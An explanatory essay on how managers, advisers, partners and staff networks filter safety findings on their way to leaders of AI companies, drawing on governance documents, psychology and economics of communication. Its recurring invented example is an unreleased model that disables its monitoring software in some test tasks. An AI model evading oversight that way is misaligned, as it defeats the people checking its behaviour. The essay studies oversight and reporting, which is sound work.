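# How advisers, partners and staff networks filter the safety information that reaches AI company leaders

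## Who tells the leaders of an AI company about risk?

A few companies build the most capable AI systems. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes Gemini. At each company, a small group of leaders (the chief executive, senior executives and board directors) decides whether to train a new system, how thoroughly to test it and when to release it. These leaders run almost none of the tests themselves, so they learn about the dangers of their products from managers, in-house safety staff, advisers they have picked, business partners, outside organisations that test the systems, and employees who talk among themselves. Together, these people form a leader's advisory network, whether or not they hold a formal post.

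Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, told O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, that his concerns range from bioweapons and cyberattacks to the mental health of people who talk to chatbots. Companies look for such dangers mainly through safety evaluations, tests usually run before release to find what harmful things an AI system can do or tends to do.

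Sometimes a result reaches the top quickly. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) reported that tests "over the past few days" had shown significant advances in the hacking ability of Astra, a model it had not yet released. The company had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out critical capabilities, the top level on its scale. It paused some of its work in response, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) confirmed the rating after further tests. This is OpenAI's own account. The company had also defined "critical" beforehand, an advantage many findings lack, since somebody has to argue for a vaguer result at every level.

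### One finding on its way up

Suppose a researcher at OpenAI gives an unreleased model two hundred office tasks, and in six of them the model switches off the software that monitors it. The example is invented, but the levels above the researcher's team are real.

The researcher is the first to decide what to report. Six runs in two hundred could indicate a serious problem or a faulty test. She can rerun the test, set the result aside until after the launch, or report it with so many caveats that readers don't take it seriously.

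Her team lead gets several such write-ups and has room for a few lines in his own report. He can ask for more evidence, which takes time. He can also reword the result, so that "the model disabled its monitoring" becomes "intermittent logging failures". He is a gatekeeper, someone who decides which information or people reach a leader.

The Safety Advisory Group sits above him. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main rulebook for severe risks, describes it as an internal group of leaders from across the company who recommend the safeguards a model needs. Its members have to condense many test results into a recommendation. If they think the existing safeguards cover the problem, they may mention the six runs only in a line of an appendix, or leave them out.

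OpenAI's executives can then approve or reject the recommendation. Someone in management also has to brief the board, so executives can influence how directors hear about both the advice and the decision.

The board's Safety and Security Committee comes last and oversees these decisions. OpenAI (2025) told governments before the Paris AI summit that the committee could delay a release until the company had resolved safety concerns. But its members can only object to problems they know about.

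### Why some filtering has to happen

Safety information can be filtered without anyone in this chain having a bad motive, because no leader has time to read all of it. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the summary of findings takes up about four pages. The analysis of a single danger, that an AI system with wide access acts against its makers' intentions, starts on page 17 and continues past page 80. Its limitations section begins on page 67. The report itself condenses the tests and logs behind it.

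Filtering means any loss, delay or softening of information, intended or not, between the person who has it and the leader who needs it. A team lead who writes "intermittent logging failures" is filtering, and so is a researcher who leaves out which computers she used, though her omission is harmless. Filtering does harm, by a reasonable test, if the leader would have decided differently, or at least asked another question, with the missing information. The test is hard to apply because the person leaving something out has to guess what the leader would have cared about, and the leader usually can't check the guess.

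Selective reporting is a kind of filtering in which someone passes on true findings but chooses them so that together they mislead. For example, an executive might tell the board about eleven safety evaluations that the model passed but not mention a twelfth, which had six bad runs.

Overruling a warning is different from filtering it. When the chief executive overrules the warning, he reads the full account of the six runs, understands it, and still releases the model on schedule. He may have been right to do so, since a leader has to weigh a warning against other things and some warnings are mistaken.

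People in a dispute have reasons to blur the difference between filtering, where a warning never reaches the chief executive, and overruling, where the chief executive reads it and rejects it. An employee whose warning was rejected may feel that nobody listened, and a chief executive who rejected a warning may later have reason to claim it never arrived. The two problems also need different remedies. A new reporting line to the board can help against filtering, but it does little against overruling unless the board has the power to say no.

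### The formal channels in late 2026

A formal channel is a reporting route that company policy or the law sets up, such as a safety committee, an audit or a whistleblower line.

OpenAI's rules are spread over several documents. One of them, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, commits the company to writing down why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable. The company draws on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations and on outside experts "as available and appropriate". It must also record the conditions under which its reasoning might stop holding, the kind of detail that short briefings tend to lose. Its sources of information about incidents include employee escalation, automated monitoring, user complaints and notices from regulators or the press. Management presents important changes to the framework to the Safety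 and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, which oversees these risks for EU purposes.

The May document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides on a release, and Axios reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting that framework. The three layers were still in place by 18 November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes safety reviews at each stage from research to public release. The determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, and the board committee oversees them. OpenAI also says that it "may" seek outside experts' input on a risk assessment. Whoever decides whether these optional reviews happen is a gatekeeper.

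The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). If the newspaper is right, the formal route for risk information stayed in place, but the group that supplied the information changed.

Fewer people make the decision at Anthropic, though more of them see the reasoning behind it. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. In-house experts assess the risks and write the draft, which colleagues then criticise. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, have the final say on whether the assessment is adequate and on any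 release that depends on it. They send the report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees outside management who choose some of Anthropic's directors, only after they have decided.

So Anthropic's directors ordinarily learn of the decision after the chief executive has made it. The exception involves what Anthropic calls marginal risk, the argument that its own systems add little danger because other companies' systems already pose it. When that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both approve the report. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, counts this among the additional oversight commitments. The safeguard has a weakness, though, because someone must judge whether the argument played a "major" role, and the chief executive and the officer are presumably the first to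 do so.

Against this, Anthropic has built in several ways round a gatekeeper:

- The board and the trust receive the internal criticism together with the report, so an objection can reach them even if the chief executive disagreed with it.
- At least 200 employees see the final report without redactions. Anthropic expects them to speak up if the public version leaves out too much.
- Staff can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously, and they have a choice of recipients, including an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about that officer, at least one recipient sits on the board.
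- The board gets a quarterly update on all such reports, including those that the company could not substantiate.

Anthropic also runs an emergency alert system and a general forum for safety concerns. In March 2026 it published an updated reporting policy that lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach. This is sensible because someone who is unsure may not want to file an accusation.

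Google DeepMind, by contrast, belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. A safety finding must pass through the parent company before it reaches the board, whose directors are also responsible for search, advertising and cloud computing. Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, internal councils such as its AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council would review and approve the response when a model reaches a warning threshold.

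### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board formed a committee on 28 May 2024 to advise it on safety. Four directors led the committee: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the chief executive (OpenAI, 2024). The other five members were senior employees, including the heads of preparedness, safety systems and security, so Altman and people who worked for him held six of the nine seats. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined in June.

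The original design had some merit. The employees on the committee knew the test results firsthand and could tell the directors about them without a go-between, though they would have had to do so in front of their boss.

Altman left the committee later in 2024, and Kolter became chair. Observers saw Altman's departure as giving the committee more independence. By November 2025 it had four members, all of them directors, according to O'Brien. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had just made Kolter's oversight a central part of the agreements that let OpenAI change its corporate structure. Kolter sits on the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Under the agreement with California, he did not join the for-profit company's board, but he could attend all its meetings and see the information it received about safety decisions.

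The extent of the committee's power is a bit unclear. O'Brien writes that it can halt a release, while Kolter said that it can "request delays" until the company has put particular safeguards in place. He would not say whether the committee had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the committee has never heard a serious warning or has heard several and let the releases go ahead. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode and a critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien that he was cautiously optimistic, particularly if the committee could hire its own staff. Without its own staff, the committee depends on what management prepares for it.

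In September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the committee and the boards of both OpenAI and its nonprofit, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board*. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) from 2017 to 2021 and later advised the US government's AI testing centre. A director with that background can interpret test results himself and is less likely to accept a summary alone.

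### Advisers, partners and staff

Leaders also hear about risk informally through personal ties, for example in a private message, at a dinner or in a staff group chat. Three sorts of people matter most in these exchanges, and each needs something from the leader.

Leaders choose their personal advisers, who depend on them for access and sometimes for fees. OpenAI also chose its more official advisers. It retained two former cybersecurity officials, Rob Joyce and John Carlin, to support its new committee in 2024, and in December 2025 it announced a Frontier Risk Council of experienced security practitioners, as Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported. Investors choose which companies to fund, though a company with plenty of offers can choose among them. They want the value of their stake to grow, and much of what they know about the company's risks comes from the leader they would be advising.

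Partner organisations are involved through contracts. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, had a say in risky releases before November 2023 through a joint Deployment Safety Board. Outside evaluators, who test a company's systems or investigate its incidents without being part of it, need the company's permission to access its systems. Anthropic acknowledges this dependence in its rules for choosing outside reviewers of its Risk Reports. Reviewers may have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationships with anyone there, and they should not be teams whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice. A full review is required only when a report covers a system that can largely automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information, although the trust can ask for one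 at other times. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has also begun to work with evaluators who have access similar to an employee's.

Staff networks form informally through shared teams, former employers and friendships, and often extend across companies. Their members still depend on their company's leader for their jobs and, in many cases, for the value of their shares. Amodei says he deliberately uses such ties. When a recruit accepts an offer because of a responsible practice at Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Amodei has an obvious interest in telling this story, but the mechanism is believable because the recruits have already turned the other jobs down and have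 little to lose by being frank.

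## Why does bad news weaken as it moves up an organisation?

An employee who finds a problem with a model has more to lose by being frank than a recruit who has turned down a job at the company, and so does every manager between her and the chief executive. Managers leave out some of the news she sends up because they are embarrassed or afraid, and they lose some of it when they summarise in good faith.

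### The reluctance to give bad news

In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser recruited people to compare deodorants. While they worked, the participants overheard that a man called Glenn Lester should phone home immediately. Some heard that there was very good news for him, others very bad news. Lester then walked in. Nine participants in the good-news group gave him the full message at once, but only two in the bad-news group did, according to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*. People with bad news were more likely to tell him to ring home without saying whether the news was good or bad, and they took longer to do it. Both groups said afterwards that they had understood the message and felt equally responsible for passing it on. Rosen and Tesser called this reluctance to pass on bad news the MUM effect, short for keeping "Mum about Undesirable Messages".

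So Lester often got a true message without the part that would have worried him. The team lead who writes "intermittent logging failures" does much the same to his superiors.

The effect also appears outside the laboratory. *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News* (Dibble, 2008) describes earlier research at an agency for disabled people, where staff took longer to tell applicants they had been refused aid than to tell them they had been granted it. In *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979), researchers pretended to lose postcards on public transport in five European cities. Finders returned more of the cards with good news than with bad, but only when the message was important, and not in Madrid.

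In one of Dibble's own experiments, 165 participants told a close friend or a stranger about a high or low score on a phony test. They hesitated longer over low scores, and friendship made no clear difference. Videotapes showed that they questioned the test's validity only when the score was low. This is probably his most relevant result for AI companies. Someone reporting a bad safety evaluation can always soften it by doubting the evaluation, and sometimes the doubt is justified. But if people raise such doubts only about bad results, good results from equally poor tests will reach leaders unchallenged.

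Psychologists disagree about why people hold back bad news, and the answer affects which remedies could work. Charles Bond and Evan Anderson had participants give test results to an accomplice posing as the test-taker. Participants who believed the test-taker could see them were slower to deliver bad results than good ones, while those who believed they were out of sight delivered both equally fast. The Decision Lab reports that Bond and Anderson interpreted the reluctance as a public display to avoid looking callous. If they are right, an anonymous reporting line should remove much of it. However, *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, a later experiment with 309 people, found the same reluctance face to face, by text message and by email. Its results better fitted a private fear of upsetting the recipient, which anonymity would do less to reduce.

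These experiments mostly measured short delays in sharing minor news, and nobody's job was at risk. They also concerned news that was bad for the person hearing it. The reluctance fades when the news doesn't affect the listener, and The Decision Lab mentions a study in which people were more willing to share bad news than good news with a bystander. This might be why staff can discuss a problem at length in a group chat while the chief executive, whose launch it would delay, hasn't heard of it.

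### Fear and futility

In *Organizational silence*, Morrison and Milliken (2000) gave that name to the widespread withholding of information about possible problems by a company's staff. The paper presents a theory and no new data. It argues that employees come to believe that speaking up is dangerous or pointless, and that they learn this largely from one another, so a newcomer may keep quiet without ever having seen a manager punish anyone.

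Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, then interviewed 40 full-time employees from consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals and other industries for 25 to 45 minutes each. Thirty-four of them (85%) had at some point felt unable to raise an issue with their bosses even though they thought it was important. About half said they were generally comfortable speaking up. The researchers sorted the reasons for silence into categories, and most people gave more than one:

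| Reason for staying silent | Share of the 40 |
|---|---|
| Own lack of experience, tenure or rank | 32.5% |
| Fear of a label such as "troublemaker" | 30% |
| A structure or culture closed to upward communication | 30% |
| Fear of damaging a relationship | 27.5% |
| Belief that it would change nothing | 25% |
| Fear of punishment, such as losing a job or promotion | 22.5% |
| Fear of harming someone else | 20% |
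| An unsupportive or unapproachable supervisor | 20% |

More people feared a label such as "troublemaker" than feared punishment. Banning retaliation can't really stop co-workers from finding someone difficult. Milliken and colleagues think the damage from the label builds gradually. Co-workers trust the labelled employee less and stop including her in discussions. She then finds it harder to get her work done, which seems to confirm what they thought of her.

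Twenty-six of the 34 people who had kept quiet about an issue said that others at work knew about it and were also uncomfortable raising it. So a leader can't assume that someone will report a problem just because many people know about it.

The sample was small and consisted entirely of part-time business students who had volunteered for a study about speaking up. The 85% also includes anyone who had stayed silent even once, so it isn't the share of warnings that get lost. A larger survey, of 845 line managers, also suggests that employees hold back. Only 29% of the first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged employees to express opinions openly, according to NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence*.

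Overruling one warning can also lead to later ones being filtered, because it can make raising them seem futile. Suppose a warning reaches a chief executive unfiltered, and he rejects it for good reasons but doesn't explain them. The people who wrote it may conclude that warnings don't matter, and the next one may never leave their team.

### Summaries that drop the uncertainty

In *Organizations* (1958), a founding text of organisation theory, James March and Herbert Simon described a less noticeable loss of information, which they called uncertainty absorption. It happens when someone draws a conclusion from a body of evidence and passes on the conclusion without the evidence.

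The invented model from earlier switched off its monitoring software in six of two hundred tasks. The researcher writes that the rate was 3%, that with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 6%, and that a fault in the test might explain some of the cases. Her team lead writes "about 3%". The Safety Advisory Group calls it a low rate, and the executive who briefs the board says the risk is low. Each version is a fair summary of the one before, but the directors can no longer tell that the true rate might be twice the measured 3%, or that another week of testing would have narrowed the range.

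March and Simon observed that summarising evidence gives the summariser power. Senior readers who receive only the conclusion can't check it against the evidence, so they have to judge the person who wrote it. Directors who can ask for the raw results are better able to check the conclusion, but only if they know there is something to ask about.

### What several layers do together

The economist Gordon Tullock, in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965), compared the way information losses add up in a tall hierarchy to the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line. Anthony Downs, also an economist, stressed in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967) that officials choose what to pass on partly to suit themselves, so their errors tend to run in the same direction instead of cancelling out. Advisers' own incentives can bias what they pass on in the same way.

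A warning that has to pass through four managers can be lost more often than not, even if each manager usually passes it on. If each does so with probability 0.8, the warning reaches the top with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. Removing two of the managers raises the figure to 64%, while keeping all four but making each 95% reliable raises it to 81%.

A company could also open more routes. How much this helps depends on who sits on them:

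| Arrangement | Chance that the warning never arrives |
|---|---|
| One route through four managers | 59% |
| Five routes, each through four different people | 7% |
| Five routes through different people, then one shared gatekeeper | 22% |
| Five routes through the same four people, who decide alike each time | 59% |

In the third arrangement, each route has three separate managers, but all five routes end at the same chief of staff, who makes one decision for all of them. Sharing that one person triples the chance of failure. In the last arrangement, the four extra routes make no difference. A safety committee, an audit, a risk register, a staff survey and a whistleblower line can look separate on an organisation chart but all depend on the same few executives. The 7% is a best case, because even separate people may decide alike if the same launch date determines their bonuses.

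Softening builds up in the same way. If a team estimates an 8% chance of a serious accident, and each of three managers halves the figure because it looks alarmist, the leader reads 1%. The leader could try to correct for this by multiplying by eight, but if the managers passed the estimate on unchanged this time, 8% becomes 64%. Downs discussed such corrections, along with using several sources and bypassing the middle layers. He also favoured messages that are hard to reword on the way up. OpenAI's predefined "critical" level for hacking ability is an example of such a message.

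The 0.8 and the halving are assumptions, and nobody has measured such figures inside an AI company. Real managers also treat messages differently. They may pass on nearly every dramatic warning but lose most of the dull ones, and a manager who fears blame or wants a larger budget may exaggerate. Milliken and colleagues cite studies from 1962, 1973 and 1974 as evidence that subordinates play down bad news. This evidence is fairly old but consistent in direction. Evidence about who does it most is less consistent, though ambition and distrust of the boss both seem to make it worse. Investigators and researchers have blamed lost warnings for the Challenger shuttle disaster and the decline of Nokia's phones.

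### Language models as another layer

When staff use a language model to condense a long safety report, they add another layer of filtering. The summary has to leave something out, and it often omits the qualifications, even though the model has no career or reputation to protect.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They checked whether summaries dropped a quantity, so that a result about certain patients became one about patients in general. They also checked whether summaries changed "reduced" to "reduces", which extends a past result to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation. For example, one abstract reported that a diabetes drug at two particular doses beat a placebo over 26 weeks in young people. A model summarised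 this as showing an effective and safe treatment.

Across all the models, the odds of such a broad conclusion were about twice as high in the summaries of abstracts as in the abstracts themselves. The increase was much larger for ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B, whose summaries drew broad conclusions 26 to 73 percentage points more often than the original texts, depending on the prompt. When the researchers told the models to avoid inaccuracies, the odds of a broad conclusion nearly doubled. The Claude models' summaries didn't differ significantly from the original abstracts.

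Human summarisers did better. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in three AI systems' summaries of medical articles than in summaries that experts had written for a medical journal's digest service. But those experts were writing for other experts, so a company's press office might have done worse.

There are two reasons to be careful with these numbers. The researchers counted changes in wording without judging whether the broader claim was justified, and a shift into the present tense is often harmless. The models are also old. The researchers chose four in January 2024 and tested the other six in March 2025, and AI companies have since released several newer generations.

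Nobody seems to have repeated the study on 2026 models. The closest test, *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), had five models rewrite findings from scientific papers and radiology reports, and measured whether the rewrites sounded more or less certain. On average, the models changed the certainty in 30% to 49% of cases, and most were one and a half to two times as likely to raise it as to lower it. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, made 20% of radiology sentences sound more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. With scientific sentences, most of the distortion came in the first rewrite.

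Larger models gave mixed results. Haiku 4.5 changed the certainty in 75% of news-style rewrites, compared with 56% for the bigger Claude Opus 4.7, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did no better than the smallest model in its family. Adding an instruction to preserve certainty to two other cautions made models raise and lower it about equally often, but they still changed it in about 40% of rewrites. The models did better with whole documents, altering the certainty of 15% to 25% of claims in academic abstracts and 2% to 5% in medical reports. Another model judged all these changes, and the researchers had properly validated it only for single sentences. Human judges often disagreed with each other about the changes.

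The two studies also conflict on practical advice. Peters and Chin-Yee recommended using Claude and setting a model's "temperature", which controls how random its output is, to zero. Belem and colleagues found that models distorted certainty more at a temperature of zero, and that Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the worst models at rewriting news. The studies measured different things, so both could be right, but a company would be unwise to choose a summariser based on either one.

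Simple facts can survive repeated handovers between AI models. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) had models pass on a brief containing twelve facts, including deadlines and prohibitions. After six handovers, a strong model had preserved at least 97% of them in every format tested, while a very small model kept only 61% to 82%. However, Zeng told the models to pass on the complete brief, whereas an executive summary is meant to leave things out. The facts were also stated without uncertainty, so the study did not test whether models would preserve it. Judgement may be harder to pass on than facts. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), all six models lost something when they passed on rules they had worked out for themselves.

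These machine errors sometimes exaggerate danger. If a model turns "the system may have disabled its monitoring" into "the system disables its monitoring", the leader is likely to be too worried, but he can ask for details. Overstating a reassuring result is more dangerous. "We found no sign of sabotage in these two hundred tasks" can become "the system does not sabotage its users", which gives the leader little reason to ask anything. Human and machine filtering can then reinforce each other, since people soften the bad results and the model makes the good ones sound more certain.

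### Does a manager's behaviour change what people report?

If fear and futility keep people quiet, managers who reduce them should hear more bad news. In a 1996 paper, Harvard organisational researcher Amy Edmondson compared medication errors across eight hospital nursing units and found higher recorded error rates in units with better leadership and teamwork. She attributed this to nurses in these units being more willing to report mistakes. She later called the underlying condition psychological safety, a shared belief that team members can safely take interpersonal risks, such as admitting an error or questioning a superior. Her 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company found that teams with more psychological safety were more likely to ask for feedback and discuss mistakes.

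Her hospital finding makes a count of warnings hard to interpret. If Anthropic's quarterly update to its board lists few suspected breaches, little may have gone wrong or staff may have stopped reporting, and the directors can't tell which from the number alone.

James Detert and Ethan Burris tested the role of managers more directly in 2007, with data from 3,149 employees and 223 managers at a restaurant chain. Employees who saw their manager as open to ideas spoke up more, and psychological safety helped explain the link. Janet Fulk and Sirish Mani had found something similar in 1986 among more than 300 employees of a public utility. According to The Decision Lab, those who trusted their supervisor and found the supervisor's communication supportive distorted less of what they passed upwards, while those who were unsure of their role distorted more.

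These studies are decent evidence that more open managers tend to have franker staff. They are weaker evidence that a manager who becomes more open will hear more, because none of them assigned managers to behave differently. Frank employees may make a manager seem open, or a well-run unit may encourage both openness and frankness. Much of the data also comes from employees who rated their boss and described their own behaviour in the same questionnaire, so a contented employee might rate both highly.

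The subject matter also differs from AI safety. A restaurant worker who suggests a better way to run the kitchen causes her manager very few problems, whereas a researcher who wants to delay a major release may cause hers a great many. Even a very open team lead improves only the first step. If he raises the chance that a warning gets past him from 80% to 100%, but the chance stays at 80% for each of the three managers above him, the warning still reaches the top only 51% of the time.

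Some employees may also stay silent for reasons that have little to do with their current boss. Detert and Edmondson found in 2011 that employees carry unspoken rules from job to job, such as not embarrassing the boss in public, not going over the boss's head and not raising a problem without solid data. The last rule would be especially harmful in an AI company, where the first sign of a dangerous ability may be six unusual test runs out of two hundred.

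## How can the choice of advisers distort what a leader learns?

A leader could try to bypass nervous managers by choosing advisers who know the subject and have no reason to fear him. But these advisers still have their own interests. An investor may want a release sooner than the chief executive does, and a consultant may want another contract.

Economists have studied what a leader can learn from advisers since the early 1980s. Kartik, in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, sorts most of their theories into two groups. The adviser can say anything in the first, and can withhold evidence but not falsify it in the second. Leaders of AI companies face both situations, because they hear general verdicts ("it's basically ready") and see test results.

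Most of these theories assume that the leader knows what the adviser wants and adjusts for it, so they describe the distortion that remains after that adjustment.

### An adviser who wants slightly more speed

Economists call a message "cheap talk" if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the listener can't check it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed that an adviser whose aims differ from the leader's can't credibly tell him exactly what she knows. At best, she can tell him which range the truth lies in.

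Suppose the safety of an AI system is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. The leader wants the release speed to equal this number, where a speed of 0 means no release and 1 means immediate release to everyone. The adviser knows the number but always wants a speed 0.1 higher than the leader would, and this 0.1 is her bias. Each one's loss is the square of the gap between the actual speed and the speed they wanted, so a gap twice as large is four times as bad.

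If the leader believed the adviser's exact figures, the adviser would add 0.1 to each. The leader would learn to subtract 0.1, so the adviser would add 0.2, and eventually the leader would ignore the figures.

Two vaguer messages do work, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". The leader sets the speed at the best guess, which is 0.15 after the first message and 0.65 after the second. If the true number is 0.25, the adviser wants a speed of 0.35. Telling the truth leads to a speed 0.20 too low, while lying leads to one 0.30 too high, so she tells the truth. The boundary is at 0.3 because, when that is the true number, she wants a speed of 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65.

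In general, the boundary between two such messages is 0.5 minus twice the bias. At a bias of 0.25 it reaches zero, "above" covers every system, and the adviser can't say anything credible. With smaller biases, she can use more than two ranges:

| Adviser's bias | Most ranges she can credibly distinguish | Leader's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.18 |
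| 0.25 or more | 1 (no information) | 0.29 |

The typical error here is the square root of the leader's average loss.

The ranges also differ in width. With a bias of 0.1, the lower one is 0.3 wide and the upper one is 0.7 wide. An adviser who favours release can be fairly precise about bad systems, because reporting bad news goes against her interest. Her good news is much vaguer, and the leader can't tell whether "above 0.3" means a barely acceptable system or an excellent one.

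The adviser is also worse off. Her average loss is about 0.041, but it would be only 0.01 if she could commit to reporting the exact number. The leader would do better even by letting her set the speed. She would always choose a speed 0.1 too high for him, but he would lose only 0.01, compared with 0.031 when he relies on her vague advice.

These figures describe the best case. There is always another possible outcome, in which the leader ignores the adviser, who then has no reason to say anything meaningful. The mathematics is sound, although Kono and Kandori's *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (2021) had to correct the proof that such ranges exist. In laboratory experiments, Hongbin Cai and Joseph Wang found in 2006 that people playing the adviser revealed more of the truth, and their listeners trusted them more, than the theory predicts. Real advisers are probably somewhat franker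 than this example implies, but the extra trust would also make a leader easier to mislead.

Moreno de Barreda extended the cheap-talk model by giving the leader private information, and found that this can make the adviser's report less informative. In many cases the leader's own information doesn't make up for the loss, so both end up worse off. One possible reason is that a leader with other evidence reacts less to each message, so the adviser can exaggerate with less risk of pushing him further than she wants.

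This is a weak argument against appointing technically trained directors, because it applies only to cheap talk, meaning claims that nobody can check. A director who can rerun a test or read its logs can check the adviser's claims.

### What a leader should make of silence

An adviser who can't falsify evidence can still leave it out. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) analysed a salesman who can report or conceal each of several pieces of data about his product but can't misreport any. Milgrom showed that a sensible buyer adopts "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything the salesman withholds is very unfavourable. The salesman then does best to disclose everything. Sanford Grossman made a similar argument in the same year.

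Suppose again that safety is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and that the adviser can prove the true figure. If the leader took silence to mean average safety, 0.5, every adviser with a higher figure would speak up. Silence would then come only from advisers with figures below 0.5, which average 0.25, so everyone above 0.25 would speak up too. This continues until only an adviser with the worst possible figure has nothing to gain by speaking.

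Milgrom's result holds only if disclosure costs nothing and the buyer can detect any withholding. The second condition often fails inside a company. In the example of the executive who tells the board about eleven passed evaluations and leaves out a twelfth, the directors don't know there were twelve.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release wouldn't hurt the firm's future earnings. One of his explanations was that investors can't be sure a manager has any information to disclose, so a manager can hide bad news by appearing to have no news.

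Suppose a company builds 100 AI systems and 20 are dangerous. For each system, there is a 60% chance that the adviser has a finding that correctly shows whether it is dangerous. She reports every reassuring finding and hides every bad one.

She will have findings on 48 of the 80 safe systems, and she reports all of them. The leader hears nothing about the other 52 systems, which are the 32 safe ones she has no findings on and all 20 dangerous ones. When she is silent about a system, the chance that it is dangerous is therefore 20 in 52, or 38%. A leader who treats her silence as uninformative keeps his estimate at 20%, about half what it should be, even though no one has told him anything false.

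How much the leader should correct his estimate depends on how likely the adviser is to have looked. With a 10% chance of a finding, her silence should raise the estimate only to 22%, but with a 95% chance, it should raise it to 83%. The correction also depends on how far he trusts her. If he thinks there is an even chance that she is honest and would report a bad finding, his estimate after her silence should be about 30%.

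People seem to correct too little for what others leave out. Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin reported an experiment in 2021 in which one participant could reveal a number to another or stay silent. Participants tended to reveal favourable numbers and withhold unfavourable ones, and those who heard nothing weren't sceptical enough. Nobody's career depended on the outcome. A chief executive with long experience of his staff might interpret their silence better than the participants did, though he might also do worse because he often doesn't know that a test took place.

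The leader can ask for a list of planned tests before anyone knows the results. He can then see which results are missing, which brings him closer to the position of Milgrom's sceptical buyer. But the adviser may respond by planning fewer tests. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei, 2015) studies a version of the cheap-talk problem in which the adviser must first acquire her information, usually at a cost. She has little reason to gather details that she can't credibly pass on, so she may filter information by not investigating rather than by leaving findings out of her report. This is much harder to detect, because there is no hidden finding for an auditor or a whistleblower to discover.

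### Subordinates who learn to agree

In *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, Prendergast (1993) explained how a company can unintentionally encourage flattery. The problem starts when a manager can't observe how hard his subordinates work and has to evaluate them subjectively.

Suppose a researcher is estimating how often a safeguard will fail. Her manager can't tell whether she has been careful, so he compares her figure with his own rough estimate and rewards her if the two are close. This is reasonable at first, because careful people who study the same safeguard tend to reach similar answers, so agreement is some evidence of effort. If she knows nothing about his opinion, she does best to test thoroughly and report what she finds.

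Suppose an employee's tests suggest a failure rate of 10%, but she has heard that her manager expects 2%. She can get closer to his figure by reporting 4%. He then takes the 4% as independent support for his view, although it largely reflects that view. He rewards her for the report, and her colleagues notice that agreeing with him is rewarded.

Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better to give up such incentive pay to keep its employees honest, even though they may then work less hard. He also expected employees' desire to conform to result in more decisions being made by superiors, who hear less honest advice than they think.

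Other economists dispute whether companies have to choose between effort and honesty. Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, showed that a well-designed contract can secure both. This is a real objection to the theory, but it is less useful to a manager who hands out promotions and praise informally, without such a contract. Block (2001), in his *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, argued that yes-men are mainly a problem for governments, since companies that rely on them lose money and tend to go bankrupt. Losses discipline a company in this way only if they come soon enough and fall on the company itself. Both conditions may fail if an AI system does serious harm to outsiders years after its release. A simpler remedy than a contract is for the manager to keep his own estimate to himself until his subordinate has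 given hers.

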